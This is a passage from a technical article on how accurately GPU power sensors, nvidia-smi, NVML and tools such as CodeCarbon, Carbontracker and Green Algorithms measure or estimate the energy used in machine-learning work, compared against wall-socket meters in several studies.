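At constant power, most cards were within 5% of the meter, and the error was proportional to the power instead of a fixed number of watts. On a 700-watt card, 5% is 35 watts, seven times the error NVIDIA stated. The likely cause is the resistor, whose resistance can differ slightly from its nominal value. The researchers found no pattern by model or manufacturer, so a user can't look up the error of a particular card.

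Part of that 5% may come from the meter. Its current reading has a tolerance of 0.5 amperes, which is 4% at the 12.5 amperes the paper uses as a normal load. But cards measured with the same meter differed from one another, so the meter can't account for all of the 5%.

Errors were much larger for changing loads. A program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100 gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor's measurement windows fell. The researchers then ran nine realistic workloads, including image recognition and the language model BERT, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each workload once and used nvidia-smi's figures without correction, their energy estimates were wrong by 39% on average and by up to about 70%.

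Their correction procedure has the following steps:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. If the sensor covers only part of the time, as on the A100, add eight short pauses, spread evenly through the repetitions. In the A100 tests each pause lasted 25 milliseconds. The pauses shift the program relative to the sensor's windows, so that different parts of it fall inside them.
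3. Do this four times, with a random delay between trials.
4. Discard the first readings, which still include the time before the program started. For a one-second average on the RTX 3090, this means the first 1.25 seconds.
5. Shift the remaining readings earlier to match them to the activity they describe.

This reduced the average error from 39% to 4.9%. The remaining error matched each card's error at constant power, and removing it would require calibrating the card with an external meter.

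The 39% figure applies to short programs that run once, so it isn't a valid margin of error for a training run that lasts for hours. The procedure is practical for a short calculation or a chatbot answer, but rarely for training a large model, because the training would have to be run 32 times.

### Newer drivers and cards

A driver update can change the power readings from the same card. Yang and colleagues found that on the RTX 3090 and similar cards, the default reading covered one second before driver version 530, 100 milliseconds in version 530, and one second again in later versions. Researchers comparing short jobs run before and after an update could mistake the resulting difference in readings for a change in the workload.

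The instant reading still updates slowly, only about ten times a second according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). The one-second average also remains in use, as *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) and later work describe.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues added the GH200, which combines a processor and a graphics chip in one package, to their tests. They found that its instant power reading includes the processor and probably the memory, while its average power reading covers only the graphics chip. The readings cover only 20 of every 100 milliseconds for the graphics chip and 10 of every 100 for the processor.

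Many newer studies use NVML's energy counter instead of power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it because one-second averages are too slow to separate the short phases of producing a chatbot answer. But researchers disagree about how reliable the counter is. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls it "exact for the purpose", while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), citing Yang and colleagues, warns that naive use on the A100 and H100 is unreliable.

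Neither position rests on a direct test. Yang and colleagues examined power readings, not the energy counter. The counter has the same gaps if it adds up the same 25-millisecond windows, but it may be much more accurate if it uses more frequent measurements inside the card. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user describes an idle RTX 6000 Ada card whose counter rose by 70 to 100 joules every five seconds, although its power reading of 32 watts implied a rise of 160 joules. A second user saw the same behaviour and found that the counter rose more slowly the more often he read the power. Neither user had a meter, so it is unclear whether the counter or the power reading was wrong.

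It can also be hard to tell whether a card has the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* found it on server cards of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, but only by querying NVML directly, because nvidia-smi's list of fields suggested it was missing. The paper says workstation cards lack the counter, but the RTX 6000 Ada in the forum post is a workstation card that has it. Yang and colleagues' tests end with Hopper, so their results may not apply to Blackwell cards.

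Users have also reported impossible values. In *Nvidia smi driver version 570 on ubuntu 24.04 shows wrong power consumption*, from March 2025, the first reading after the computer started was 752 watts. In *RTX 5000 Ada Laptop GPU reports invalid 588–593 W power draw*, a laptop card showed almost 600 watts while suspended and 9 to 37 watts when awake. A tracker that applied a single 752-watt reading to a 15-second interval would add about 3 watt-hours, which is negligible for a week of training but could account for most of the result in a one-minute test.

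### The same benchmark, read in two ways

EA-HAS-Bench is a collection of energy and accuracy figures for image-recognition networks. Researchers use it to develop software that searches for efficient network designs without training every candidate. Its developers used NVML to measure energy for the original paper, but their published code uses nvidia-smi.

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the data collection to see whether this mattered. They trained 500 networks on one H100, querying nvidia-smi ten times a second, and compared the results with readings from a precise power meter connected to the whole server. To isolate the graphics card's power, they subtracted RAPL's figures for the processor and memory from the meter's readings, along with a fixed 811 watts for everything else.

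For single epochs, the correlation between nvidia-smi's readings and the meter's was only 0.64. In 39% of the 53,850 epochs, the program collected ten or fewer readings over an average of about 12 seconds, when it should have collected about 120. All of these epochs appeared to have low power. When the researchers excluded them, the correlation rose to 0.95.

They then trained another 20 networks with the same procedure but read the power through NVML. The correlation for single epochs was 0.99, both for these readings and for CodeCarbon, which also uses NVML. The sensor was the same in every case, so the fault lay in how the program collected its readings. Kocher and colleagues did not establish the exact cause, but a program that calls nvidia-smi repeatedly has to start it and parse its text output each time, which takes longer than querying NVML directly.

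Over full training runs, nvidia-smi's figures also had a 0.99 correlation with the meter's, so they ranked the networks well by energy use, but they were still too low. The median run used 67 watt-hours, and nvidia-smi's median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12%. Some of the shortfall may come from the 811 watts that the researchers subtracted, because the true figure varied from 783 to 941 watts depending on the load.

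Experiment Impact Tracker also gets its graphics-card readings from nvidia-smi, while Carbontracker uses NVML. Missed readings could therefore have contributed to their disagreement in 2021, although nobody has tested this.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

A delay in the power reading at the start of a job matters less the longer the job runs. Suppose a card's power draw jumps from 60 to 300 watts, and the reading, a one-second average, takes a second to reach the new level. The tracker misses about 120 joules. That is 4% of the energy used in a ten-second job, but 0.004% of the energy used in a run of 2 hours and 44 minutes, the longest in Bannour and colleagues' study.

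Random sampling errors also shrink with the square root of the number of readings. An A100 produces 36,000 readings an hour, so if each were wrong by 30% in a random direction, the hour's average would be wrong by about 0.16%. Errors may not average out this way if the workload repeats exactly in step with the sensor. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the A100, a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds gave errors with a standard deviation of up to 30%, even over many repetitions. In a long training run, small variations in step length would probably keep the workload from staying in step with the sensor. For example, a step of 101 milliseconds would drift through the sensor's whole cycle in about ten seconds.

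A resistor that reads 5% low, by contrast, stays 5% low however long the measurement runs. This hardly affects a comparison of two programs on one card, because both figures are wrong by the same proportion. It does affect comparisons between cards, since one may read 5% low and another 5% high. Across thousands of cards these errors may partly cancel, but Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

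Software mistakes also persist in longer runs. A tracker that counts a processor twice does so throughout the job, and one that mishandles counter overflows leaves more energy out of its total with each overflow. If readings go missing mainly when power is high, as may have happened with EA-HAS-Bench, a longer run adds more of the same error.

A faulty resistor is therefore a poor explanation for the 73% gap between the two trackers. If both read the same card, the resistor's error would move both figures in the same direction. Even on two different cards, one reading 5% low and the other 5% high, the gap would be only about 10%.

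## What happens when a tool assumes power draw instead of reading it?

At constant power, most graphics-card sensors read within 5% of an external meter. A tool without a sensor reading has to assume a power figure, and the error can be many times larger.

### Rated power multiplied by running time

The simplest method assumes that the hardware draws its TDP for the whole run, so energy is TDP multiplied by running time. Analysts often have no better option for a model someone else trained, because they can rarely obtain power readings months or years later. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), Meta uses this method to estimate the carbon footprint of training its Llama models.

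The real draw is usually lower than the rating, because a rating has to cover the heaviest load the machine might face and few jobs load every part that heavily. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes a server with a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test and drew a median of 7.9 while training a Llama model, although its graphics cards were 93% busy on average. Over 24 hours, the rated figure gives 245 kWh and the median about 190, so an estimate based on the rating would be 29% too high. That fits the later study of H100 servers, in which even demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of TDP and estimates based on TDP were wrong by 27% to 37%.

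Some analysts therefore assume a power draw below TDP. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) multiplies TDP by 0.9 to estimate the energy language models use to answer questions, citing measurements of 85% to 95% of TDP for cards under heavy use. Its estimates still differed from Carbontracker's readings, sometimes widely, depending on whether the card was an SXM model, which mounts directly on a server's circuit board, or a PCIe model, which plugs into a standard slot.

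Two versions of a GPU can share a name but have different power ratings. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists a TDP of 250 watts for a PCIe version of NVIDIA's A100 and 400 watts for an SXM version. If a calculator's only entry for the A100 is 250 watts, an SXM card can draw far more than that without exceeding its own rating.

Hardware can also exceed its own TDP. This is less likely for a graphics card on a long job, because the card lowers its clock frequency as it approaches its power limit. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) treats the H100's 700-watt TDP as roughly the most the card can sustain. However, Lannelongue and colleagues warn that a processor can draw double its TDP when it uses hyperthreading, which runs two streams of instructions on each core. They still consider TDP a sensible estimate in most situations.

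### Scaling by utilisation

Green Algorithms scales TDP by utilisation, so a chip at 60% utilisation counts as drawing 60% of its TDP. Lannelongue and colleagues set the default utilisation to 100% because monitoring every job is impractical, and because repeating an old job just to measure its utilisation would cause more emissions.

Their estimate for BERT, a language model from 2018, shows how much the factor matters. They assumed 64 V100 cards running for 79 hours at a usage factor of 62.7%. The published result of 754 kg of CO2-equivalent can be reproduced with a 300-watt rating, a PUE of 1.67 and a carbon intensity of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour:

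**64 × 300 W × 0.627 × 79 h × 1.67 × 475 g/kWh ≈ 754 kg**

At the default of 100%, the same job would come to about 1,203 kg, which is 59% more.

The default can cause larger errors on processors. If a researcher reserves 16 cores for a program that keeps only four busy, the calculator's processor figure is four times what it would be with the correct utilisation. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a desktop computer, described in the next section, in which the default gave results far from a metered reference while monitored utilisation came close.

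### Why a busy card need not draw much power

Multiplying TDP by utilisation assumes that power rises linearly from zero watts when a chip is idle to TDP at full load. *Computing Within Limits* (2024) calls this an oversimplification, because modern chips change their clock frequency and switch off whole cores to save energy.

The standard formula for dynamic power (here, the part of a chip's power that comes from its transistors switching) shows why that matters:

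**dynamic power = α × C × V² × f**

In this formula, α is how active a part of the chip is, C is a constant for the hardware, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If a chip lowers both its voltage and its frequency by 20%, its dynamic power falls by almost half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), even if it is busy the whole time. The chip also draws some power regardless of its activity, so the line should start above zero.

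For graphics cards, "utilisation" usually means the share of time in which at least one kernel, a small program that runs on the card, was active. A kernel counts as active even when it is waiting for data from memory or using only a small part of the card.

Lee and colleagues measured pairs of matrix multiplications that took about the same time but drew different amounts of power. A graphics card divides its work among many processing units (the A100 has 108), and a job ends when the busiest unit finishes. Two jobs can therefore take equally long even if one leaves many units idle. In one such pair, the card drew 54 watts for one job and 150 for the other. In a second pair, both jobs spread the work equally, but one reused data from the card's cache more often instead of fetching it from main memory, which takes more energy. The card drew 197 watts for that job and 236 for the other. A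 kernel was running throughout all four jobs, so the usual utilisation figure would be 100% for each.

In a larger study, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained language models on six types of graphics card in almost 3,000 runs. They varied the batch size, the number of training examples the card processes at once. AMD's MI210 reported 100% utilisation at every batch size, but its average power rose from 72 watts for a batch of one to 148 watts for a batch of 128. On the NVIDIA cards, utilisation was 40% to 55% for a batch of one. NVIDIA's L4 has a TDP of 72 watts, so multiplying that by utilisation would give 29 to 40 watts, but the card drew 63.

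Utilisation is still informative if someone first measures how a particular card's power changes with it. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line to each card's power measurements instead of assuming one that runs from zero to TDP. On the A100, utilisation then accounted for 87% of the variation in power. On the L4 it accounted for only 17%, partly because that card's power hardly varied.

### Better predictors of power

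Instead of utilisation, Enskat and Wiesner wanted a measure that software can calculate before a job runs. Their candidate was based on FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications of decimal numbers that make up most of a neural network's work. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, compares the speed at which a card does useful work with the maximum speed in its specifications:

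**MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token ÷ peak FLOPS**

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, plus an amount that depends on the length of the text. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token. If an A100 trains it at 20,000 tokens a second, the card performs about 120 trillion useful operations a second. Its peak is 312 trillion at the usual precision, so the MFU is 38%.

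A straight line from MFU to power, fitted separately for each card, had an average error of about 10%, ranging from 3.5% on the L4 to 13.7% on the MI210. Fitting a separate line for each combination of card, numerical precision and batch size reduced the error to about 1%. That 1% was measured on the same runs used to fit the lines, so errors could be larger on new jobs.

MFU is a poor guide to power when memory limits the card's speed. This happens with a batch of one, because the card spends most of its time moving data:

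| Card | MFU, batch of 1 | Power, batch of 1 | MFU, batch of 128 | Power, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.4% | 189 W | 28.1% | 307 W |
| L40 | 0.4% | 200 W | 31.8% | 315 W |
| L4 | 0.5% | 63 W | 22.3% | 70 W |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 0.8% | 111 W | 35.5% | 201 W |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 0.3% | 97 W | 14.9% | 169 W |
| MI210 | 1.2% | 72 W | 44.3% | 148 W |

With a batch size of one, every card did less than a thirtieth as much useful work per second as with a batch size of 128, but most still drew roughly half to two thirds as much power, and the L4 drew 90% as much. Generating a chatbot's answer one token at a time is also limited by memory, so Enskat and Wiesner do not recommend estimating its power draw from MFU alone, though they did not test this case.

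EnergAIzer, a program by Lee and colleagues, makes a more detailed estimate by predicting how busy six parts of the card will be, including the main memory, the cache and the units that multiply matrices. It applies the dynamic-power formula to each part and adds the card's idle power. A prediction takes about two seconds and does not require running the job. The average error was 8% on the two types of card used to calibrate the program. It was 7% on the H100, which was not used for calibration, and 13% on the L40S, which uses a different kind of memory.

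Both studies treated readings from the cards' own sensors as the true values, so their error figures do not include the sensors' errors. Both methods also depend on earlier power measurements, which the common calculators do not use. The methods are intended for people who design or simulate computing systems.

### Estimates that start from the number of operations

If nobody published a model's training time, an analyst can estimate it by dividing the total number of operations by the speed of the hardware. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for many of the 5,227 most popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Fewer than 0.2% of the site's entries have the emissions field filled in. The paper estimated that training the 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 24,000.

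Their energy estimate multiplies the power of the hardware by the training time:

**energy = (N × P × R × PUE) × (F × A) ÷ (θ × N × R)**

N is the number of graphics cards, P is the rated power of one card, R is a utilisation factor, F is the total number of operations, and θ is the card's speed in operations per second. A is a factor of at least 1 that adds time for restarts, debugging and warming up.

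N and R appear in both the power and the time, so they cancel out:

**energy = P × PUE × F × A ÷ θ**

A lower utilisation makes the job take longer but reduces the assumed power by the same proportion, so the energy estimate doesn't change. Wang and colleagues describe θ as sustained speed, but their example for the A100, 312 trillion operations a second, is the peak speed that Enskat and Wiesner took from NVIDIA's specifications. With that value, and A set to 1, the estimate is the energy a card would use if it ran at peak speed and full rated power until the job finished.

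Real cards are slower, and their power draw does not fall in proportion to their speed. Suppose the billion-parameter model above trains on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At 20,000 tokens a second, one A100 needs 278 hours. If it draws 320 watts on average, it uses 89 kWh. With a 400-watt rating and a PUE of 1, the formula gives only 43 kWh, whatever the value of R. A would have to be about 2.1 to make up the difference.

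Operation counts can predict power well when the model that uses them is fitted to measurements. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* uses such a model to predict the power H100 servers draw during training from the number of operations per server. Its average error was 11.5%, less than half that of estimates based on TDP.

### CodeCarbon's fallback for processors

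If CodeCarbon can't read the RAPL counters on a Linux machine, it looks up the processor's TDP in a list of more than 2,000 Intel and AMD models. If the processor is not on the list, CodeCarbon normally assumes 4 watts for each thread the chip can run at once. If it can't identify the processor at all, it assumes 85 watts.

It then converts the TDP into a power figure with one of two formulas. In "machine" mode, the default, which covers everything running on the computer, the formula is:

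**power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)**

Load is the share of the processor's time that is busy, from 0 to 1. In "process" mode, which covers only the user's program, power is simply TDP multiplied by the program's share of the processor's capacity. For a processor with a TDP of 100 watts on which nothing else is running, the results are:

| Load | Machine mode | Process mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 W | 0 W |
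| 25% | 11 W | 25 W |
| 50% | 21 W | 50 W |
| 75% | 48 W | 75 W |
| 100% | 100 W | 100 W |

If the user's program is the only one running, process mode gives the higher figure at any load between about 10% and 100%, even though it should give the lower one because it counts only that program. Someone who ran the same job in both modes could mistake this for a difference in what the modes cover.

According to the documentation, nothing in the code justifies the cube, the 10% minimum in machine mode or the lack of a minimum in process mode. A cube would fit a processor that handles lighter loads by lowering its voltage and frequency together, as in the dynamic-power formula. But a processor can also be 50% busy by running at full speed half the time, and then a straight line rising from its idle power would fit better.

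Setting `force_cpu_power` can make CodeCarbon's estimate worse. CodeCarbon normally treats the value as the processor's TDP rather than a fixed power draw, so if a user enters 65 watts in machine mode, the reported power varies from 6.5 to 65 watts with the load. The setting also stops CodeCarbon from reading RAPL, even on a computer where the counters work.

### How far off is the fallback?

CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* reports that, on the processors its developers tested, the estimate ranged from about 60% below the RAPL reading to 190% above it, depending on the processor and the load. When RAPL showed 50 watts, the estimate could be from about 20 to 145 watts. This range applies only to machine mode.

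The documentation refers readers to its "Accuracy and validation" page for the measurements behind this range. CodeCarbon also describes a test comparing the estimate with RAPL on two rented servers, one with an AMD EPYC 8024P and the other with two Intel Xeon E5-2620 v3 processors. The description gives no results and ends with an unfilled placeholder, "see the notebook XXX". The range alone doesn't show whether errors near +190% are common or come from one processor at one load.

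The effect on the total depends on how much of the power goes to the processor. In the invented desktop example from the first section, the graphics card drew 220 watts, the processor 40 and the memory 20. If the graphics card and memory figures are correct, the fallback's two extremes would have the following effects:

| Job | Correct total | Processor estimate 60% too low | Processor estimate 190% too high |
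|---|---|---|---|
| With the graphics card | 280 W | 256 W (−9%) | 356 W (+27%) |
| Processor and memory only | 60 W | 36 W (−40%) | 136 W (+127%) |

### Memory

CodeCarbon estimates memory power by assuming a number of modules based on total capacity, for example two for 8 gigabytes and four for 32. On ordinary Intel and AMD computers, it assigns 5 watts to each of the first four modules and gradually less to any others, with a total minimum of 10 watts.

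Green Algorithms' fixed 0.3725 watts per gigabyte gives very different results for computers with little or a great deal of memory:

| Memory | CodeCarbon | Green Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 10 W | 3 W |
| 32 GB | 20 W | 12 W |
| 64 GB | 20 W | 24 W |
| 128 GB | 38 W | 48 W |
| 1 TB | 38 W | 381 W |

Lannelongue and colleagues took their constant from published measurements. CodeCarbon's documentation describes the 5 watts and the reductions for additional modules as "asserted values that appear reasonable, not measurements", with no source in the code. It still presents counting modules as the better approach, because a server with a terabyte of memory in eight modules does not draw 128 times as much memory power as a laptop with 8 gigabytes.

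CodeCarbon assumed 3 watts per 8 gigabytes until version 3, which came out in April 2025. For the terabyte server, that rule gives 384 watts, ten times the current figure. A team that upgraded the software between two identical runs on such a server would see its reported memory energy fall by 90%. Users can instead enter a wattage in `force_ram_power`, preferably by measuring the modules' power, or otherwise by counting the modules and estimating it. Unlike the processor setting, this one replaces CodeCarbon's estimate directly.

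### Finding out which method a tool used

Calculators and Eco2AI always estimate the processor's power, but CodeCarbon's method depends on the computer, so the user has to check the messages it prints at the start of a run. "CPU Tracking Method: RAPL" means CodeCarbon is reading the counters. "RAPL - Permission denied" means the counters exist but CodeCarbon can't open them. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this warning is easy to miss in a notebook, in an automated job or when a training program changes the logging settings. Saving these messages with the results lets later readers check which method CodeCarbon used.

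On Linux, CodeCarbon often lacks permission to read power draw, but an administrator can grant it permanently in about two minutes, according to CodeCarbon. This fix isn't available on most Macs with Apple's own chips, because a normal installation always uses the load formula there.

The problem is harder to fix on virtual machines, which share one physical computer among several users, because most have no RAPL counters. According to AMD's *Testing Your Cloud's Power Efficiency*, only Amazon cloud customers who rent a whole physical server can read the processor's power data. Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, usually lack the counters too, but users can give a container read-only access to them on a computer they control.

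Processor-only jobs on a virtual machine are therefore the most exposed to these assumptions, since CodeCarbon usually has to estimate everything it reports.

Jobs on graphics cards can have the opposite problem, because CodeCarbon has no TDP-based fallback for the card and leaves it out if it can't use NVML or AMD's equivalent. Some cards report their power but have no energy counter, including NVIDIA cards older than the V100 and many that a cloud provider has divided among customers. For these, CodeCarbon reads the power once a second, so it can miss brief changes. If a card reports zero watts, CodeCarbon logs one warning and continues. In the desktop example, omitting the card's 220 watts would reduce the total from 280 watts to 60, which is 79% too low.

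## How close do the tools come to a meter at the wall socket?

A meter at the wall socket measures all the electricity the machine draws, so a tracker that covers only the processor, graphics cards and memory should read lower, even if its sensors are perfect. Few researchers have measured the difference. According to the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), most studies of how much energy language models use to produce answers rely on software readings.

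### Three tests on the same type of server

Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters*, tested nine tools on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight V100 graphics cards, two 20-core Intel processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. It belongs to Grid'5000, a French network of research computers. A precision meter recorded the server's total power once a second. The jobs were standard benchmarks, not machine learning. EP generates random numbers, MG makes heavy use of memory and LU simulates the flow of a fluid. The researchers ran each benchmark on the processors and on the graphics cards, ten times per experiment, and removed PUE from the tools that add it.

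Four of the tools report power over time, and their readings rose and fell with the meter's (a correlation of about 0.95). But in the processor benchmarks, the tools showed roughly 150 to 250 watts while the meter showed over 1,000, partly because the tools left out the idle graphics cards. After some of the graphics-card benchmarks, the power at the wall stayed high for a while, probably because the fans were still cooling the cards.

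CodeCarbon came closer to the meter than the other two Python trackers, Carbontracker and Experiment Impact Tracker. In the processor benchmarks, it reported almost twice as much energy as the other tools that read RAPL. Jay and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely cause is CodeCarbon's estimate for memory. Version 2.0.0, which they used, assumed 0.375 watts per gigabyte, or 192 watts for this server. That is about as much as the other tools reported for the processors and memory together.

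Bouza Heguerte and colleagues used the same type of server, also on Grid'5000, and published CodeCarbon's figures for each component. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, which took about a minute on one card, and a larger one to remove noise from images, which took about two hours on all eight. They repeated both jobs on a laboratory server with three TITAN Xp cards and on a desktop with one TITAN V.

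The table shows each tracker's energy figure as a percentage of the meter's, without PUE. CodeCarbon and Eco2AI ran in the mode that covers the whole machine.

| Machine and job | CodeCarbon | Carbontracker | Eco2AI | Experiment Impact Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, 57 seconds | 96% | 66% | 55% | 13% |
| DGX-1, 2 hours | 80% | 64% | 52% | 63% |
| Laboratory server, 45 seconds | 102% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
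| Laboratory server, 73 minutes | 95% | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Desktop, 57 seconds | 85% | 65% | 52% | – |
| Desktop, 109 minutes | 88% | 85% | 68% | – |

These percentages come from dividing the published energy figures. They match the researchers' summary except for Eco2AI on the two-hour job, where the summary gives 60% but 1.10 out of 2.10 kWh is 52%. The paper also says that Eco2AI and Experiment Impact Tracker reported more energy than the meter. This is probably a mistake, because the tables show both tools below the meter every time, and the researchers describe both tools' estimates as low elsewhere in the paper.

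The 102% is weak evidence that CodeCarbon overestimated. The meters on the laboratory server and the desktop recorded only once a minute, so each short job on those machines has a single meter reading. The table also shows individual runs, not averages, although the researchers repeated some experiments to check that the results were consistent.

The component figures support the memory explanation. In the two-hour job on the DGX-1, CodeCarbon assigned 0.22 kWh to the processors, 1.09 kWh to the cards and 0.37 kWh to memory. The memory figure is an average of 185 watts, close to the 192 watts expected from the rule. Without the memory estimate, CodeCarbon would have reported 62% of the metered energy, slightly less than Carbontracker's 64%. In the one-minute job it would have reported 67%, against Carbontracker's 66%. CodeCarbon therefore came closer to the meter on this server because it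 assumed a figure for memory, not because its readings were better.

CodeCarbon has since dropped that rule, which its documentation now calls "not a good measure". The current version would assume 38 watts for this server's memory, which would lower CodeCarbon's result for the two-hour job from 80% of the metered energy to about 66%. A more realistic memory estimate can therefore move a tracker's total further from the meter reading, because the old overestimate partly made up for equipment the tracker leaves out.

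Experiment Impact Tracker's 13% is low for a different reason. It assigns a program only its share of the hardware's activity, and the digit-recognition job kept the processors 5% busy and the cards 0.3% busy. The machine would have used most of the metered energy without the job, so this method should produce a low figure.

The calculators' results depended heavily on how busy the cards were. For the two-hour job on the DGX-1, ML CO2 Impact's method gave 4.80 kWh, 2.3 times the metered energy, because it assumed eight cards at a full 300 watts when their average utilisation was 14%. Green Algorithms, with measured utilisation and no PUE, gave 1.15 kWh, 55% of the metered energy. On the desktop, where the card was 77% utilised, ML CO2 Impact's method gave 0.45 kWh for the long job and Green Algorithms gave 0.37, compared with 0.40 on the meter. Jay and colleagues also found that calculators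 often came closer to the meter's reading than trackers did, except on the MG benchmark. Assuming full power can make up for the equipment that a calculator ignores, but only if the hardware is busy.

CodeCarbon did much worse in a third study, reporting only 54% to 58% of the metered energy on a server with the same processors and cards. Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures*, trained three image-recognition networks on two datasets, ran each combination three times and took the median.

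The processor readings were probably wrong. For one network, CodeCarbon reported 0.77 kWh for the cards, 0.41 for memory and only 0.04 for the processors. If the server had 512 gigabytes of memory and CodeCarbon assumed 192 watts for it, the run lasted about 2.1 hours. The two processors would then have averaged 19 watts together, implausibly low for chips rated at 135 watts each. CodeCarbon also returned negative energy values in some runs, which can happen when a tracker mishandles a counter overflow. If CodeCarbon had counted the processors at their full rated power, its total would have been nearly 80% of the meter's, so faulty processor readings could explain much of the difference from Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' result.

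Running a tracker added little to the metered energy. Jay and colleagues measured an average increase of under 1%. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues measured increases of 0 to 1.6% for most tools and 3.5% for Eco2AI, which queries the operating system for both processor and memory use. Running all the trackers at once added about 7%.

### Total or dynamic energy as the reference

The percentages so far compare each tool's figure with the machine's total energy. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used dynamic energy, which is the total minus what the machine would have used while idle. They reasoned that the total includes equipment such as fans, so it is not directly comparable with figures from tools that cover only the processor, memory and graphics card.

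The test machine was a desktop with an eight-core Intel processor, 64 gigabytes of memory and two RTX 2080 Super graphics cards, but the jobs used only one of the cards. A Tapo P110 smart plug measured the power at the socket every two seconds. The four jobs were training two small image classifiers (on the MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets), training the larger ResNet18 on ImageNet, and fine-tuning the language model BERT (training the existing model further) to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset.

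For each job, the researchers compared nine energy figures, running the job five times for each method that needed a run:

- Carbontracker's prediction after one epoch, and its measurement of the whole run
- CodeCarbon
- Eco2AI
- Green Algorithms with its default utilisation of 100%, and with utilisation monitored during the run
- an estimate from the number of operations and the card's TDP
- the smart plug's total energy, and its dynamic energy

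Carbontracker, CodeCarbon and Green Algorithms with monitored utilisation came closest to the dynamic energy. Eco2AI was also close on the small jobs but did worse on ImageNet and SQuAD. The estimate from operations was far off, and for the image jobs it was well below all the others, perhaps because it ignores the energy used to move data.

Green Algorithms' default estimate was far too high, and was the only estimate above the total measured at the plug. The default assumes 100% utilisation, so it counts about 369 watts for the processor, one card and the memory (95 + 250 + 24) regardless of the job. The gap between the default estimate and the one based on monitored utilisation was smaller for the two heavier jobs, because they kept the hardware busier.

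The order of the tools also depended on the job. Of the three tools closest to the meter, Carbontracker usually gave the lowest figure, followed by CodeCarbon and then Green Algorithms with monitored utilisation, but this order changed for BERT. Eco2AI gave a higher figure than Green Algorithms with monitored utilisation on some jobs and a lower one on others.

The researchers also left the computer idle for ten minutes and recorded the average power each method reported:

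| Method | Idle power |
|---|---|
| Green Algorithms, monitored utilisation | 2 W |
| Eco2AI | 25 W |
| Carbontracker | 28 W |
| CodeCarbon | 52 W |
| Smart plug | 66 W |

CodeCarbon's reading is 24 watts higher than Carbontracker's, which is exactly 0.375 watts for each of the 64 gigabytes of memory. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest instead that Carbontracker reads lower because it isolates the user's program. But Bouza Heguerte and colleagues describe Carbontracker as covering the whole machine, and the memory estimate is enough to explain the difference. Green Algorithms' figure is 2 watts, although its usual method would assign about 24 watts to the memory alone, so the researchers evidently scaled the memory by utilisation too.

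These idle readings make dynamic energy an unsuitable reference for CodeCarbon and Carbontracker. Both tools count idle power, which dynamic energy excludes, and omit fans and power-supply losses, which it partly includes. The two mismatches can cancel out and make a tool look accurate.

Suppose this desktop draws 300 watts at the wall during a job. This example is invented apart from the idle readings. Subtracting 66 watts gives a dynamic power of 234 watts. If both trackers detect 85% of that increase, or 199 watts, and add it to their own idle readings, the results are:

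| Tracker | Reading | Share of total power | Share of dynamic power | Share of dynamic power after subtracting the tracker's own idle reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | 251 W | 84% | 107% | 85% |
| Carbontracker | 227 W | 76% | 97% | 85% |

CodeCarbon looks more accurate when compared with total power, and Carbontracker when compared with dynamic power, although both detected the same increase. Only the last column compares the tools fairly with dynamic power, because it subtracts idle power from both the tool's reading and the meter's. The gap between CodeCarbon's reading and dynamic power is larger for a light job. If the wall meter read 100 watts, dynamic power would be 34 watts and CodeCarbon would report about 81.

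Comparing the tools with dynamic energy, which excludes idle power, instead of total energy would also reverse their ranking on the DGX-1. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that the machine drew about 745 watts when idle (their paper gives the unit as watt-hours), which accounted for 84% of the metered energy in the short job and 73% in a shortened version of the long one. In the full two-hour job, idle power would account for about 1.49 of the 2.10 kWh, leaving 0.61 kWh of dynamic energy. CodeCarbon, the closest tracker to the total, reported 2.8 times the dynamic figure, while Eco2AI, the furthest from the total, reported 1.8 times. In the one-minute job, Experiment Impact Tracker would move from last place to first, with 1.6 watt-hours against a dynamic figure of about 1.2.

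### CodeCarbon and a fixed estimate on a recent workstation

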